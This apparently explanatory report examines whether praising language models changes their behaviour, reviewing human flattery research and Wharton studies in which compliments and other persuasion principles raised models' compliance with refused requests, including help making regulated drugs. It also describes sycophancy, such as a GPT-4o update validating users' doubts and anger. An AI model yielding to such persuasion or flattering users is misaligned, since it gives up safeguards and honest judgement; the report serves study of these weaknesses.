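# Does Praising an AI Model Change What It Will Do?

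## What counts as praising a model, and how can its effect be measured?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to text. Users often praise them. Some mean it, some do it from habit, and some hope to get a better answer or one the model would otherwise withhold. Researchers can test whether praise has an effect by sending a model the same request twice, once on its own and once after a compliment, and comparing the replies.

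Suppose two users give a model the same cover letter. One writes, "Tell me whether this letter is ready to send," and gets a list of faults. The other writes, "You are the sharpest editor I have ever worked with. Tell me whether this letter is ready to send," and gets a yes. The letter is the same, so the verdict should be too. But one pair of replies cannot establish that the compliment caused the difference, even if it is the obvious explanation. A model's output is partly random, so the plain request might have gotten a yes on a second try. The complimentary message is also longer and warmer, and it mentions editors, and any of these differences could have changed the answer.

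### Praise, flattery and sycophancy

Praise is a favourable statement by a user about the model, its abilities or its work, whether or not the user means it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for the praise that models give to users, counting positive evaluations of someone's attributes, performance or products. It sorts these by whether they target the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Praise of a model can be sorted the same way, and the target matters because "that summary was accurate" gives a model more information than "you are a genius" does.

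Flattery is praise that is exaggerated or that the user gives in order to get something. Communication researchers distinguish it from lying. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that a flatterer can stick to true statements and inflate the merits or leave out the faults. A model can infer a user's motives only from the text. An admirer and a manipulator who type the same sentence give it the same input, so an experiment can vary how extravagant the praise is, or whether an obvious favour follows it, but not sincerity itself.

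Du and colleagues also think that users seldom flatter AI systems, because flattery brings them no reward. That is a reasonable guess about most conversations, but it assumes that praise doesn't change what a model will do, which is what the experiments test. If a compliment made a model more likely to grant a request it would otherwise refuse, flattery would bring users a reward.

Praising a model is different from sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement, for instance by agreeing with a false claim. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become too eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. Agreement can be appropriate, so *From Preference Data to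 Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as sycophancy only when the context called for correction or resistance. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study of how people perceive chatbots, found that sycophancy has three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excessive, unwarranted compliments from a model to a user are called sycophantic praise.

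A model's tendency to comply after being praised might be a form of sycophancy, but the definitions of sycophancy leave this unclear. A user who praises a model and then asks for something forbidden has made no claim for the model to agree with.

Several other cues travel with praise and need separating from it:

- An opinion about the task. "I think this letter is excellent" evaluates the letter, not the model.
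- Politeness and thanks. "Please" evaluates nothing, and "thank you" acknowledges a service without judging it. According to *How Human is AI?* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has suggested that users drop both, since they use electricity without much improving the answers.
- Claimed friendship, as in "we are family".
- Trust. "I rely on you" describes the user, although it hints at a good opinion of the model. This one is a borderline case.
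- Pleading, which describes the user's need.

Politeness has its own literature, and *Mind Your Tone* (2026) warns that its effects differ between models and that any finding depends on the words chosen to represent "polite" and "rude". The same warning applies to praise. Real messages also mix praise with other cues. One prompt in the persuasion experiments in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) combined praise with claimed kinship by telling the model that it understood the user and that the two were like family.

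### How developers make a model

A model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Tone helps with this prediction because, as Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text more readily than it answers a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a strong base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. A model that had gone through the next stage of training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

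That next stage is post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner and set limits. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect judgements about which of several answers people prefer, and use these to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among its reward signals.

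Post-training also teaches a model to decline some requests, and such a reply is called a refusal. The compliance rate is the share of requests of a given kind that a model carries out. Some replies neither clearly comply nor clearly refuse, so researchers have to state how they count them. When Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to call the user a jerk, in one reply the model said it could do so if that would help, added some advice about self-kindness, and did not produce the insult.

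Some researchers look inside the model as well as at its replies. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the internal direction that goes with some feature, a researcher can average the activations over examples that have the feature, average them again over examples that lack it, and subtract:

*w* = mean(*h* with the feature) − mean(*h* without it)

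Here *h* stands for the activations and *w* for the direction. Steering means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. If behaviour changes in step with α, the direction helps to cause the behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

Steering can also show whether two behaviours share a cause. In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) steered a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model towards agreeing with false claims. Its rate of doing so changed by about 17 percentage points on average across layers. The largest side effect, on either justified agreement or praise of the user, averaged about one point.

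### Three ways praise could act

Praise can give a model information about its earlier work. If a user writes "that answer was right," it is sensible for the model to stick with the same method on the next problem. Praise of an outcome carries the most information of this kind, and praise of the model in general carries almost none. Timing also matters, because a compliment can only be feedback on an answer if it comes after one.

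Praise can also signal what kind of conversation this is. In human writing, compliments turn up in fan mail, banter between friends and sales pitches, and a model that learned by predicting such writing may shift its register to match. Often that does no harm. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) proposes a standard for social cues in general, under which an assistant may adapt its tone to the user but should not change its core judgement unless the facts change. By that standard, the model may give a chattier reply to the cover-letter request that includes praise, but it should not judge the letter more favourably.

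The third possibility is social pressure, the only one of the three that is clearly a fault. The praise has no bearing on the request, but the model gives in anyway, much as a person might feel obliged to return a kindness. The term describes only the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has vanity or feelings.

A single reply can't show whether praise acted as information, a signal, or pressure, but a tester can check for them one at a time. To check for information, the tester can state the same fact without the compliment, such as "The answer key agrees with your last reply." To check for a signal, the tester can keep the warmth but direct it at someone else, such as a helpful colleague. An effect that neither comparison explains is probably due to pressure, although this reasoning works by elimination and is only as reliable as the list of alternatives.

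### What a sound test needs

Measuring the effect of praise depends on a good comparison prompt. A matched control resembles the test prompt in length, tone and context but lacks the feature under test. In a good example from Meincke and colleagues, both prompts contained admiration, but only the test prompt directed it at the model. The test prompt told the model that it was very impressive compared with other language models, while the control said that humans are very impressive compared with other animals.

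The seven controls in that experiment were all supposed to be neutral, yet the compliance rate for the same harmless insult ranged from 2% to 90% across them. Incidental wording can evidently change a model's behavior a great deal. A result from one compliment and one control may therefore apply only to those two sentences, so a sound test uses several versions of each.

It also checks that the compliments work only as compliments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement and assigned each one of seven tactics. One was flattery, which they defined as praising the model to create pressure to reciprocate. Two automated judges then rated a sample of 210 messages without being shown the assigned tactics. Both detected the assigned tactic in 75.7% of the sample, but they agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23.3%. These figures combine all seven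 tactics, but they are still a reason for caution about treating the "flattery" messages as pure praise. The researchers also say that their labels do not isolate mechanisms.

Two recent studies show how to keep the rest of a prompt constant, though neither tests praise of the model. Huang and colleagues wrote each situation in eight versions: a neutral one, six that open with a social cue such as confidence, distress or a wish for reassurance, and one that asks for independent judgement. They compared versions within each situation, which separates a model's baseline sycophancy from the effect of a cue. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, presented the same content either as a third party's account or as the user's own. The reply to the third-party version serves as the model's independent opinion, so researchers don't have to decide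 which answer is right.

Because replies vary at random, each prompt has to run many times. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that the Wharton experiment ran each one 1,000 times. Repetition gives a precise compliance rate only for the prompt being repeated. To draw conclusions about other prompts, a study needs many different requests, and its margin of error should reflect how much they differ from one another. Huang and colleagues estimate that margin by bootstrapping. They redraw their set of situations at random 1,000 times, recalculate the result each time, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

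The replies must then be graded, often by a language model called an LLM judge. Judges differ in strictness. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three models grade the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement, the strictest flagged 42.1% and the most lenient 30.6%. A difference between two conditions therefore means little unless the same judge graded both. In a test of praise, researchers should also remove the compliment from the request before showing it to the judge, in case compliments sway judges too.

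Finally, the test must separate praise from opinion. "You are a superb editor, and I think this letter is excellent" contains both, and a model that calls the letter excellent may be yielding to either. A two-by-two design can separate them by testing prompts with praise, a stated opinion, both, or neither. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly varied the correctness of a user's claim and the presence of praise independently, though there the praise came from the model. Suppose the cover letter has a serious fault. The invented figures below give the share of replies calling it ready to send.

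| | No praise | Praise of the model |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion stated | 20% | 22% |
| User calls the letter excellent | 40% | 55% |

Praise alone adds 2 points here, and the opinion alone adds 20. Once the user has stated the opinion, praise adds 15. The difference between praise's two effects, 15 points and 2, is the interaction, and it would suggest that praise mostly amplifies agreement. If praise alone had raised the figure from 20% to 35%, it would have an effect even without an opinion to agree with. A study that compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would find a rise of 35 points but could not separate the effects of praise, the opinion and their interaction.

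### How large is an effect?

Suppose a model grants 10 of 100 requests without praise and 15 of 100 with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, and the relative increase is 50%, since 5 is half of 10. The odds of a request being granted are 10 to 90 without praise and 15 to 85 with it, so the odds ratio is (15/85) ÷ (10/90), or about 1.59. The same results can therefore be reported correctly as "five more requests in every hundred", "a 50% increase" or "59% higher odds". These figures differ because the first compares the change with all requests, the second with the number granted without praise, and the third with the odds of a request being granted without praise.

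The starting rate does much of the work, as three cases with the same 5-point rise show.

| Granted without praise | Granted with praise | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | +50% | 1.59 |
| 50% | 55% | +10% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 95% | +6% | 2.11 |

Relative change also depends on whether one counts compliance or refusals. In the first row, compliance rises by half, while refusals fall from 90 to 85, a drop of under 6%. A reader can calculate all the other measures from the two raw rates, but cannot recover those rates from "50% more likely" alone.

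None of these measures shows whether the difference is due to chance. With 100 independent requests in each condition, the 95% interval around the 5-point rise is roughly −4 to +14 points, so praise might have had no effect. With 1,000 requests in each condition and the same rates, the interval narrows to about +2 to +8 points.

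## How does praise work on people?

Psychologists have run experiments on compliments and flattery since the 1960s, and their explanations are a natural starting point for asking why praise might sway a language model. Much of the work goes back to Edward Jones's book *Ingratiation* (1964). Ingratiation means making oneself liked in order to gain influence, through tactics such as praising people, doing them favours and agreeing with their opinions. A sycophantic model similarly agrees with its user's opinions.

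Jones also described the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a person stands to gain from someone's goodwill, the more reason they have to flatter, but the more suspect the flattery looks. For example, an employee who praises the boss's judgement the week before promotions are announced has a lot to gain from the compliment, but the boss is less likely to believe it then.

Flattery seems to work, at least a little. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked that person. The effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the rater was its target or an observer. The averages cover several tactics, so they don't isolate the effect of praise. They do suggest that liking is a poor measure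 of influence, since a manager can come to like a flatterer and still rate their work only slightly higher.

### Why targets believe what onlookers doubt

*Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), by the psychologist Roos Vonk, examines how targets and onlookers differ in their response to flattery. According to the summary of the research in *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), people judge those who flatter them favourably because they want to believe good things about themselves, a wish psychologists call self-enhancement. Onlookers get no such benefit from the flattery and are more likely to suspect a motive.

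Rogers and colleagues then examined how observers judge the person being flattered. In seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in total, observers often concluded that a leader who granted a flatterer a favour had naively fallen for the flattery. They thought such leaders less competent. The effect on perceived warmth was mixed, and leaders whom the observers didn't know could gain from looking generous.

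Onlookers aren't a neutral baseline, however. In *Observing flattery*, the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta argue that people who watch someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, even when the compliment seems sincere. Some of the gap between targets and onlookers may therefore come from the onlookers' discomfort rather than the target's vanity.

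People can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. In the experiment reported in *Sincere praise and flattery*, faces on a screen praised participants, who correctly judged the flattery to be more flattering and less reliable than the sincere praise. The flattery still made them happier than the control feedback did, though less happy than sincere praise. They also preferred the flattering faces to the control faces. The more a participant tended to seek praise, the less they favoured the sincere faces over the flattering ones (a correlation of −0.42).

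Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) examines how a compliment affects someone who has seen through it. It distinguishes explicit attitudes, which people form deliberately, from implicit ones, which arise automatically. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where both authors worked, participants read a department-store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. Those given only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than those who could take their time. The participants with more time had apparently corrected for the store's obvious motive.

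In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately and 80% of those who decided three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that by then the correction had become harder to recall, while the automatic good feeling had not. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that 55 students saw the flattering mailing, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

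In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford tested whether people are susceptible to flattery from computers and whether it affects them as human flattery does. They had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave each person one of three types of feedback. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, which reviews related work, reports that people flattered by a computer performed better and liked the computer more than people who received no feedback or criticism from it. One follow-up found that people reacted to a computer's flattery as they do to a human's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that flattered users mistake the machine for a person, because experienced users should be the least likely to make that mistake.

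### Praise before a favour

Most of these studies measure how people feel about the flatterer. Finding out whether praise gets someone to do something requires counting actions. *Giving and Receiving Compliments* (2020), citing Grant, Fabrigar and Lim (2010), describes "compliment manipulation", the everyday practice of complimenting someone to make them more likely to go along with one's wishes.

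The most precise measurements of praise's effect come from *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions* (Kirchler and Palan, 2017), in which three experimenters each ordered ice cream from the same 36 McDonald's salespeople in Innsbruck and Munich. One placed a plain order, another added, "You have the best ice cream in town," and the third tipped about 13% in advance. They arrived at five-minute intervals, took turns in the roles and weighed the cones outside. A plain order got 106 grams on average. The compliment added 11.2 grams, or about 11%, and the tip added 20.6 grams.

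The researchers repeated the experiment with durum doner, a meat wrap, visiting the same sellers on five consecutive working days. On average, a compliment added about 9 grams to a wrap of roughly 413 grams, a much smaller share than with the ice cream. But the effect of compliments grew from about 3 extra grams on the first visit to more than 23 on the fifth, while tips added 17 grams both times.

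This is good evidence that a compliment can change behaviour, but the plain order was not a matched control. It was shorter and less friendly, and a remark about the nice weather might also have earned a bigger cone. The experimenters knew which role they were playing and may have smiled more when they gave the compliment. The compliment also praised the product, and Kirchler and Palan point out that a generous seller could have learned from it how much the customer valued the food, in which case it worked partly as information.

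In an experiment at Leiden University, praise instead made people less helpful. The Leiden Psychology Blog's *Need help?* describes how participants solved a Sudoku puzzle and were then complimented on their performance, complimented on their appearance or given no compliment. The researcher then dropped some pens, pretending it was an accident. Participants praised for their performance picked up fewer pens than those given no compliment, and those complimented on their appearance fell in between. Yet both complimented groups liked the researcher more. The blog calls the findings preliminary and gives no sample size, so they can't outweigh the ice cream result, but they do show that people can like someone more after a compliment and still help them less.

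### Praise as a label

Some compliments tell people what kind of person they are. Psychologists call this labelling, and they have tested it mainly with requests for help. In a field experiment reported in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973), canvassers told some donors that they were charitable and some people who refused to give that they were uncharitable. When a canvasser for a second charity came later, donors labelled charitable gave more than unlabelled donors, and refusers labelled uncharitable gave less than unlabelled refusers. Kraut hypothesised that a label changes both how people see themselves and what consequences they expect from their behaviour.

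In *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016), the psychologist Dariusz Dolinski describes several experiments of this kind. In one, Strenta and DeJong (1981) gave students a fake personality test. They told some students that the results showed they were kind and thoughtful, and others that they were more intelligent than most. They told another group only that the results would take a week and that kindness was one of the traits being studied. On leaving the laboratory, each student saw someone drop 500 index cards.

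Goldman, Seever and Seever (1982) stopped people outside a university library to ask for directions. They thanked some of them, and told others that they were very helpful and had been a big help. Inside the library, a different experimenter asked them to volunteer for two hours answering phones for a charity that served disabled children. Bolkan and Andersen (2009) asked people, without complimenting them, whether they considered themselves helpful. Everyone said they did. The researchers then asked whether they would take part in a 30-minute survey.

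| What people heard first | Share who helped | Share in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Test result: kind and thoughtful | 70% | 50% (no feedback) |
| Test result: more intelligent than most | 36% | 50% (no feedback) |
| "You are very helpful", with thanks | 67% | 40% (thanks only) |
| "Are you a helpful person?" | 77% | 29% (no question) |

The library experiment comes closest to isolating praise, because its comparison group also gave directions and received thanks. Praise raised compliance by 27 percentage points over that group. Only 17% agreed in a control group that nobody had stopped outside, so much of the total rise came from having already done a small favour, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. After a rude comment ("You're not very helpful"), 20% agreed, barely more than in the control group.

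Strenta and DeJong's students who were still waiting for their results are also a useful control, because they had heard kindness mentioned but hadn't been told they were kind. Mentioning the trait was not enough to increase helping, since 50% of them helped, the same as with no feedback.

### Which mechanism does the work?

Psychologists have offered at least five explanations for these results. People may like someone who praises them and do more for people they like. They may feel they owe something in return, as the norm of reciprocity requires. Praise may put them in a good mood, which may make them generous. They may want to think well of themselves (self-enhancement), and so not examine a compliment, or the person behind it, too closely. Or they may try to live up to the description.

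Liking is prominent among the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, which Meincke and colleagues later tested on models. Liking explains why flatterers get better ratings, but it doesn't easily explain the result with the Leiden pens. It also can't explain why praise worked in the library, where the person who made the request had not given the compliment.

Reciprocity has the same problem there, because the strangers who helped owed the second experimenter nothing. It better explains the food-counter results, where the person who gave the compliment also received the ice cream. A proper test of reciprocity needs a comparison with someone the participants owe nothing. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) included such a comparison, although it tested favours and not praise. Participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different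 computer.

Some of the evidence against the mood explanation comes from the students whom Strenta and DeJong called intelligent. Fewer of them helped than of those who heard nothing, even though being called intelligent is pleasant. An experiment on a Californian beach, reported by Dolinski, also suggests that mood isn't the explanation. Pratkanis and Uriel (2011) asked surfers to sign a petition to have the underside of all new surfboards painted yellow with purple polka dots. Surfers who had been complimented on their surfing were twice as likely to sign, but a compliment on their wetsuit made no difference.

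A surfer might care more about surfing than about wetsuits, so the two compliments may not have been equally pleasing. Pratkanis and Uriel's next experiment avoids this objection. They complimented Frisbee players and recreational dancers on their skill, then asked them to support a compulsory student course in either "Tanzimat Frisbee" or "root dancing", neither of which exists. Praise made the Frisbee players more willing to endorse the Frisbee course but not the dance course, and the dancers showed the reverse pattern. Any liking, gratitude or good mood that the compliment produced should have increased support for both courses, but the role of expert applied only to the course that matched the person's skill. Experts are supposed to know about their subject, so asking what Tanzimat Frisbee is would make a player seem less of an expert.

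A label can work through self-image even without a compliment. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. They were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic and, two days later, less likely to agree to help with a food drive. Telling signers that they were helpful had the opposite effect. Bolkan and Andersen's question also worked without praise, though the effect was smaller in writing. When a written questionnaire included a similar question, 50% of people agreed to help, against 32% without it, a gap of 18 points compared with 48 face to face.

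Self-enhancement explains why people believe praise. In a test described in HKUST's account of Chan and Sengupta's work, some participants wrote about one of their own good qualities before they read the flattering leaflet, and the leaflet then failed to improve their implicit attitude to the store. If people accept flattery because they want to feel good about themselves, those who already do should need it less. Medical Economics adds that flattery worked better on students who had first criticised themselves. The same desire may also matter among chief executives. Rogers and colleagues cite research on flattered chief executives by Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) as part of the evidence that flattery raises its recipient's self-esteem and social status.

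These mechanisms can operate together, and which one matters most probably depends on the request. Serving someone a slightly larger ice cream is a natural way to return a kindness. Endorsing a non-existent sport is harder to explain that way, but someone might do it to act as they think an expert would.

### What would each mechanism predict for a language model?

A language model can reproduce these patterns without a self-image or feelings. If people in written conversations tend to grant requests after a compliment, a model trained to predict text will tend to continue such conversations the same way, whatever made people grant them.

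Writing is a biased record of behaviour, though. People rarely write down that they gave in to flattery, but novelists, gossips and moralists often describe others who did. In the fable by Aesop that Rogers and colleagues quote, the fox flatters the crow into dropping her cheese, then advises her to get some common sense. A model may therefore have learned to be suspicious of flattery as well as to give in to it, and experiments on people can't show which tendency is stronger in the model.

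If liking is the mechanism a model has picked up, other forms of warmth, such as claiming friendship or a shared hobby, should work about as well as praise. The effect should also extend to most of the user's requests.

If praise works through reciprocity, its source should matter. A compliment from the person making the request should work better than the same compliment quoted from a stranger, and a favour or a promised tip should work too. The food sellers became more generous over five days, but a model with no memory between conversations could show a similar increase only within one long conversation.

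A learned version of the good-mood effect would be the least selective of these mechanisms. Cheerful news about the user's holiday should raise the model's compliance as much as praise does, so praise would show no advantage over a control prompt with an equally happy tone.

Self-enhancement is the hardest mechanism to apply to a model, because in people it depends on wanting to think well of oneself. A tester can still check one of its predictions without deciding whether a model wants anything. The tester could show a model a conversation in which a user flatters another assistant and ask how sincere the user seems, then address the same flattery to the model and ask again. A higher rating the second time would match the bias of people who are flattered. If the ratings were the same, self-enhancement would be a poor explanation for any effect of praise on that model.

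Labelling transfers most easily from people to models. A compliment that calls an assistant helpful, cautious or expert describes a character, and a text predictor tends to continue in character. The effect should then depend on which trait is praised. "You are so helpful" should increase compliance, while "You have such good judgement about what not to answer" should increase refusals. Praise for a model's chemistry should affect its answers about chemistry more than its answers about law, and might make it more willing to explain a reaction that doesn't exist. Asking the model whether it is helpful should also increase compliance, without any praise. A tester who tried only "You are so helpful" could easily mistake the effect of the label for a response to flattery in general.

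A flatterer's motive is most obvious when lavish praise comes immediately before a request that the model would normally refuse. If a model has learned to read such messages as an onlooker would, the ingratiator's dilemma implies that praise should have its smallest effect there, or even backfire, and should do more for harmless favours. Putting several unrelated messages between the compliment and the request might weaken the suspicion. In Chan and Sengupta's experiment, a three-day delay helped the flatterer, but they attribute this to people's conscious correction for the flattery becoming less accessible. A model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, as long as it fits within the model's limits, so a similar delayed effect would need a different explanation.

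## Does praise make a model grant requests it would otherwise refuse?

Two studies have tested this directly, and in both, a compliment made models more likely to grant a request they often refuse. In the 2025 study, a compliment raised compliance with a request for a harmless insult by 21 percentage points. In the 2026 study, which tested newer models with requests for help making regulated drugs, it raised compliance by 7 points.

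The same team, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran both studies. It tested seven principles of influence from the work of co-author Robert Cialdini, with praise representing the principle of liking. The other six were authority (citing an expert), commitment (getting a smaller request granted first), reciprocity (doing the model a favour), scarcity (adding time pressure), social proof (suggesting that others do the same) and unity (claiming a shared identity).

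### An insult and an anaesthetic

In the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each request and each principle of persuasion, they ran 1,000 conversations with a persuasive prompt and 1,000 with its matched control, 28,000 in total. In the prompt for the liking principle, the user expressed admiration for the model, which the control replaced with admiration for humans.

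Praise raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%, an odds ratio of about 2.5. A language model graded each reply as a yes or a no. It was given only the reply, so the compliment couldn't have affected the grading directly.

Praise did not increase compliance with the lidocaine request. GPT-4o mini gave instructions in 99.9% of the control conversations and 99.6% of those with praise, so compliance had almost no room to rise. This was the only one of the 14 combinations of principle and request without a significant increase.

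Yet when the lidocaine question came with no preamble, as in the control for commitment, the model gave instructions only 0.7% of the time. The control for liking put a few friendly sentences around the question, without praising the model, and the model almost never refused. Those sentences increased compliance far more than the compliment did in either study. They had less effect on the request for an insult, which succeeded 18.8% of the time on its own, 28.3% in the friendly control, and 49.6% in the version with praise.

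The team ran another 70,000 conversations with requests involving three more insults and two more drugs. Averaged over all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance by 28 percentage points, compared with 39 for the original two requests. The researchers also piloted all seven requests on a larger model, GPT-4o. In 22 of the 49 pairings of principle and request, GPT-4o either always complied with the control or never complied with either prompt. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. These averages don't isolate praise, but they show how much an effect measured on one model and one request can shrink with other models and requests.

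### Six regulated substances

The insult was a mild test, since the user had asked for it and would be its only target. In the second study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked models for help making regulated substances. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so each model worked through the request in writing before answering.

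The researchers drew candidate substances from official US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, and ran a pilot on every one. They then picked one substance from each of six categories, including steroids, opioids and stimulants, choosing only from those that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, for a total of 126,000.

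| Principle | Control | With the principle | Rise (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |

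The odds ratio for liking is (26/74) ÷ (19/81), or about 1.5. The published percentages are rounded, so the exact value could be between 1.4 and 1.6.

The 7-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the two rates for liking is an average over 9,000 conversations, and if those conversations were independent, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 6 to 8 points. But the researchers wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle, and a different compliment might have had a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

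An average over three models can also hide large differences between them. The researchers report that compliance rose in all 21 combinations of a model and a principle, and that 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Praise must therefore have raised compliance in all three models, and significantly in at least one, but their public summary gives no separate figures for praise in each model. Unity, another of the principles, raised compliance by an average of 22 points. But according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for the steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the request was said to come from the model's own sister instead of a stranger.

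Some of the 7-point increase may come from replies that changed from refusals to partial answers. Because newer models often give part of an answer, the researchers graded replies as refusals, partial answers that withheld key details such as quantities, or full procedures. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the overall rates of 35.3% and 51.3% as shares of conversations in which models complied "in some capacity", which suggests that partial answers counted as compliance. If so, the increase in full procedures may be smaller than 7 points.

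A language model did the grading here too. Human raters checked 70 of the conversations, and their grades agreed well, though far from perfectly, with the model's (a correlation of about 0.73). Random grading errors would make the effect look smaller than it is if they were equally common with and without praise, but errors more common in one condition could distort it in either direction.

### What the compliment added

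In the team's published example, the two liking prompts described the same situation and implied that the model had dealt with such questions before, but only one praised the model, saying it had explained them clearly.

The shared history could persuade a model even without praise, because it provides an apparent precedent for answering such questions. Comparing the compliment with a bare request would therefore have measured the effects of praise and precedent together.

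The prompt with praise still implied a stronger precedent than its control, because someone who explains a subject clearly has presumably given full answers, while someone who has only discussed it may have declined to go into detail. It also expressed appreciation, which is closer to thanks than to a judgement of the model's ability.

The compliment might also have worked as a label, because it described the model as good at exactly what the user was about to request, as in the experiment with the Frisbee players. A tester could tell these possible causes apart by praising the model's poetry before making the same request, or by stating, without praise, that its past explanations had been complete. If praise for poetry worked equally well, neither precedent nor a matching label could be the main cause.

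The 2025 compliment didn't have this problem, because calling a model impressive and unique has nothing to do with insults. It also had a larger effect, but the model, the request and the grading were all different, so the comparison can't show that general admiration works better than specific praise.

### Is praise a weak tactic?

Liking comes near the bottom of the 2026 table, but that doesn't show that models resist flattery better than they resist authority or a claim of kinship. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles this way because the size of each effect depends on how they worded the principle. They compared a mild compliment with a claim to be the model's sister, and a more lavish compliment might have done better or much worse.

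The control rates are another reason for caution. All seven controls used the same requests and models, yet average compliance ranged from 19% in the control for liking to 57% in the control for social proof, a gap of 38 points and more than five times the effect of praise.

As in 2025, the published example of the commitment control is the bare question. Models complied with the commitment controls 47% of the time on average, but only 26% of the time when they received the compliment. So a user who just asked would apparently have had a better chance than one who used the whole flattering prompt. The most likely explanation is that the scene-setting in both liking prompts made the models more cautious, and the praise only partly offset this.

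Because the starting rates differ, the ranking also depends on the measure used. Praise raised compliance by 7 points from a starting rate of 19%, a relative increase of 37%. Social proof raised it by 19 points from 57%, a relative increase of 33%, so praise ranks slightly higher by this measure. By odds ratio, praise is level with scarcity, and both are well behind social proof.

The results also describe only borderline requests, because the researchers selected substances on which the models wavered, so that persuasion could make a difference. This doesn't bias the comparison between prompts, since both used the same substances. If the odds ratio of 1.5 held for all requests, praise would raise compliance from 50% to 60%, but from 1% only to about 1.5%. It may not hold for the most dangerous requests, which neither study tested. A model might refuse those so consistently that a compliment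 has no effect.

Even for borderline requests, asking again might work better than praise. Two independent attempts with a 19% chance each would succeed at least once 34% of the time, compared with 26% for a single attempt with praise. The real benefit of a second attempt is probably smaller, because the 19% averages substances that models often help with and substances that they nearly always refuse.

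### Other comparisons

Few other researchers have reported the effect of praise separately, and they mostly measured something other than refusal. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more likely to comply with harmful requests rewritten using forty persuasion techniques, including compliments. However, the prompts stopped working after developers updated the models.

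*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicting instructions rather than refusals. The researchers gave five open-weight models two harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it. With nothing to favour either instruction, the models usually tried to follow both. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second and recorded how often the models followed only the second instruction. They wrote about 30 phrases for each of 13 strategies, a much better sample of wordings than a single pair of prompts.

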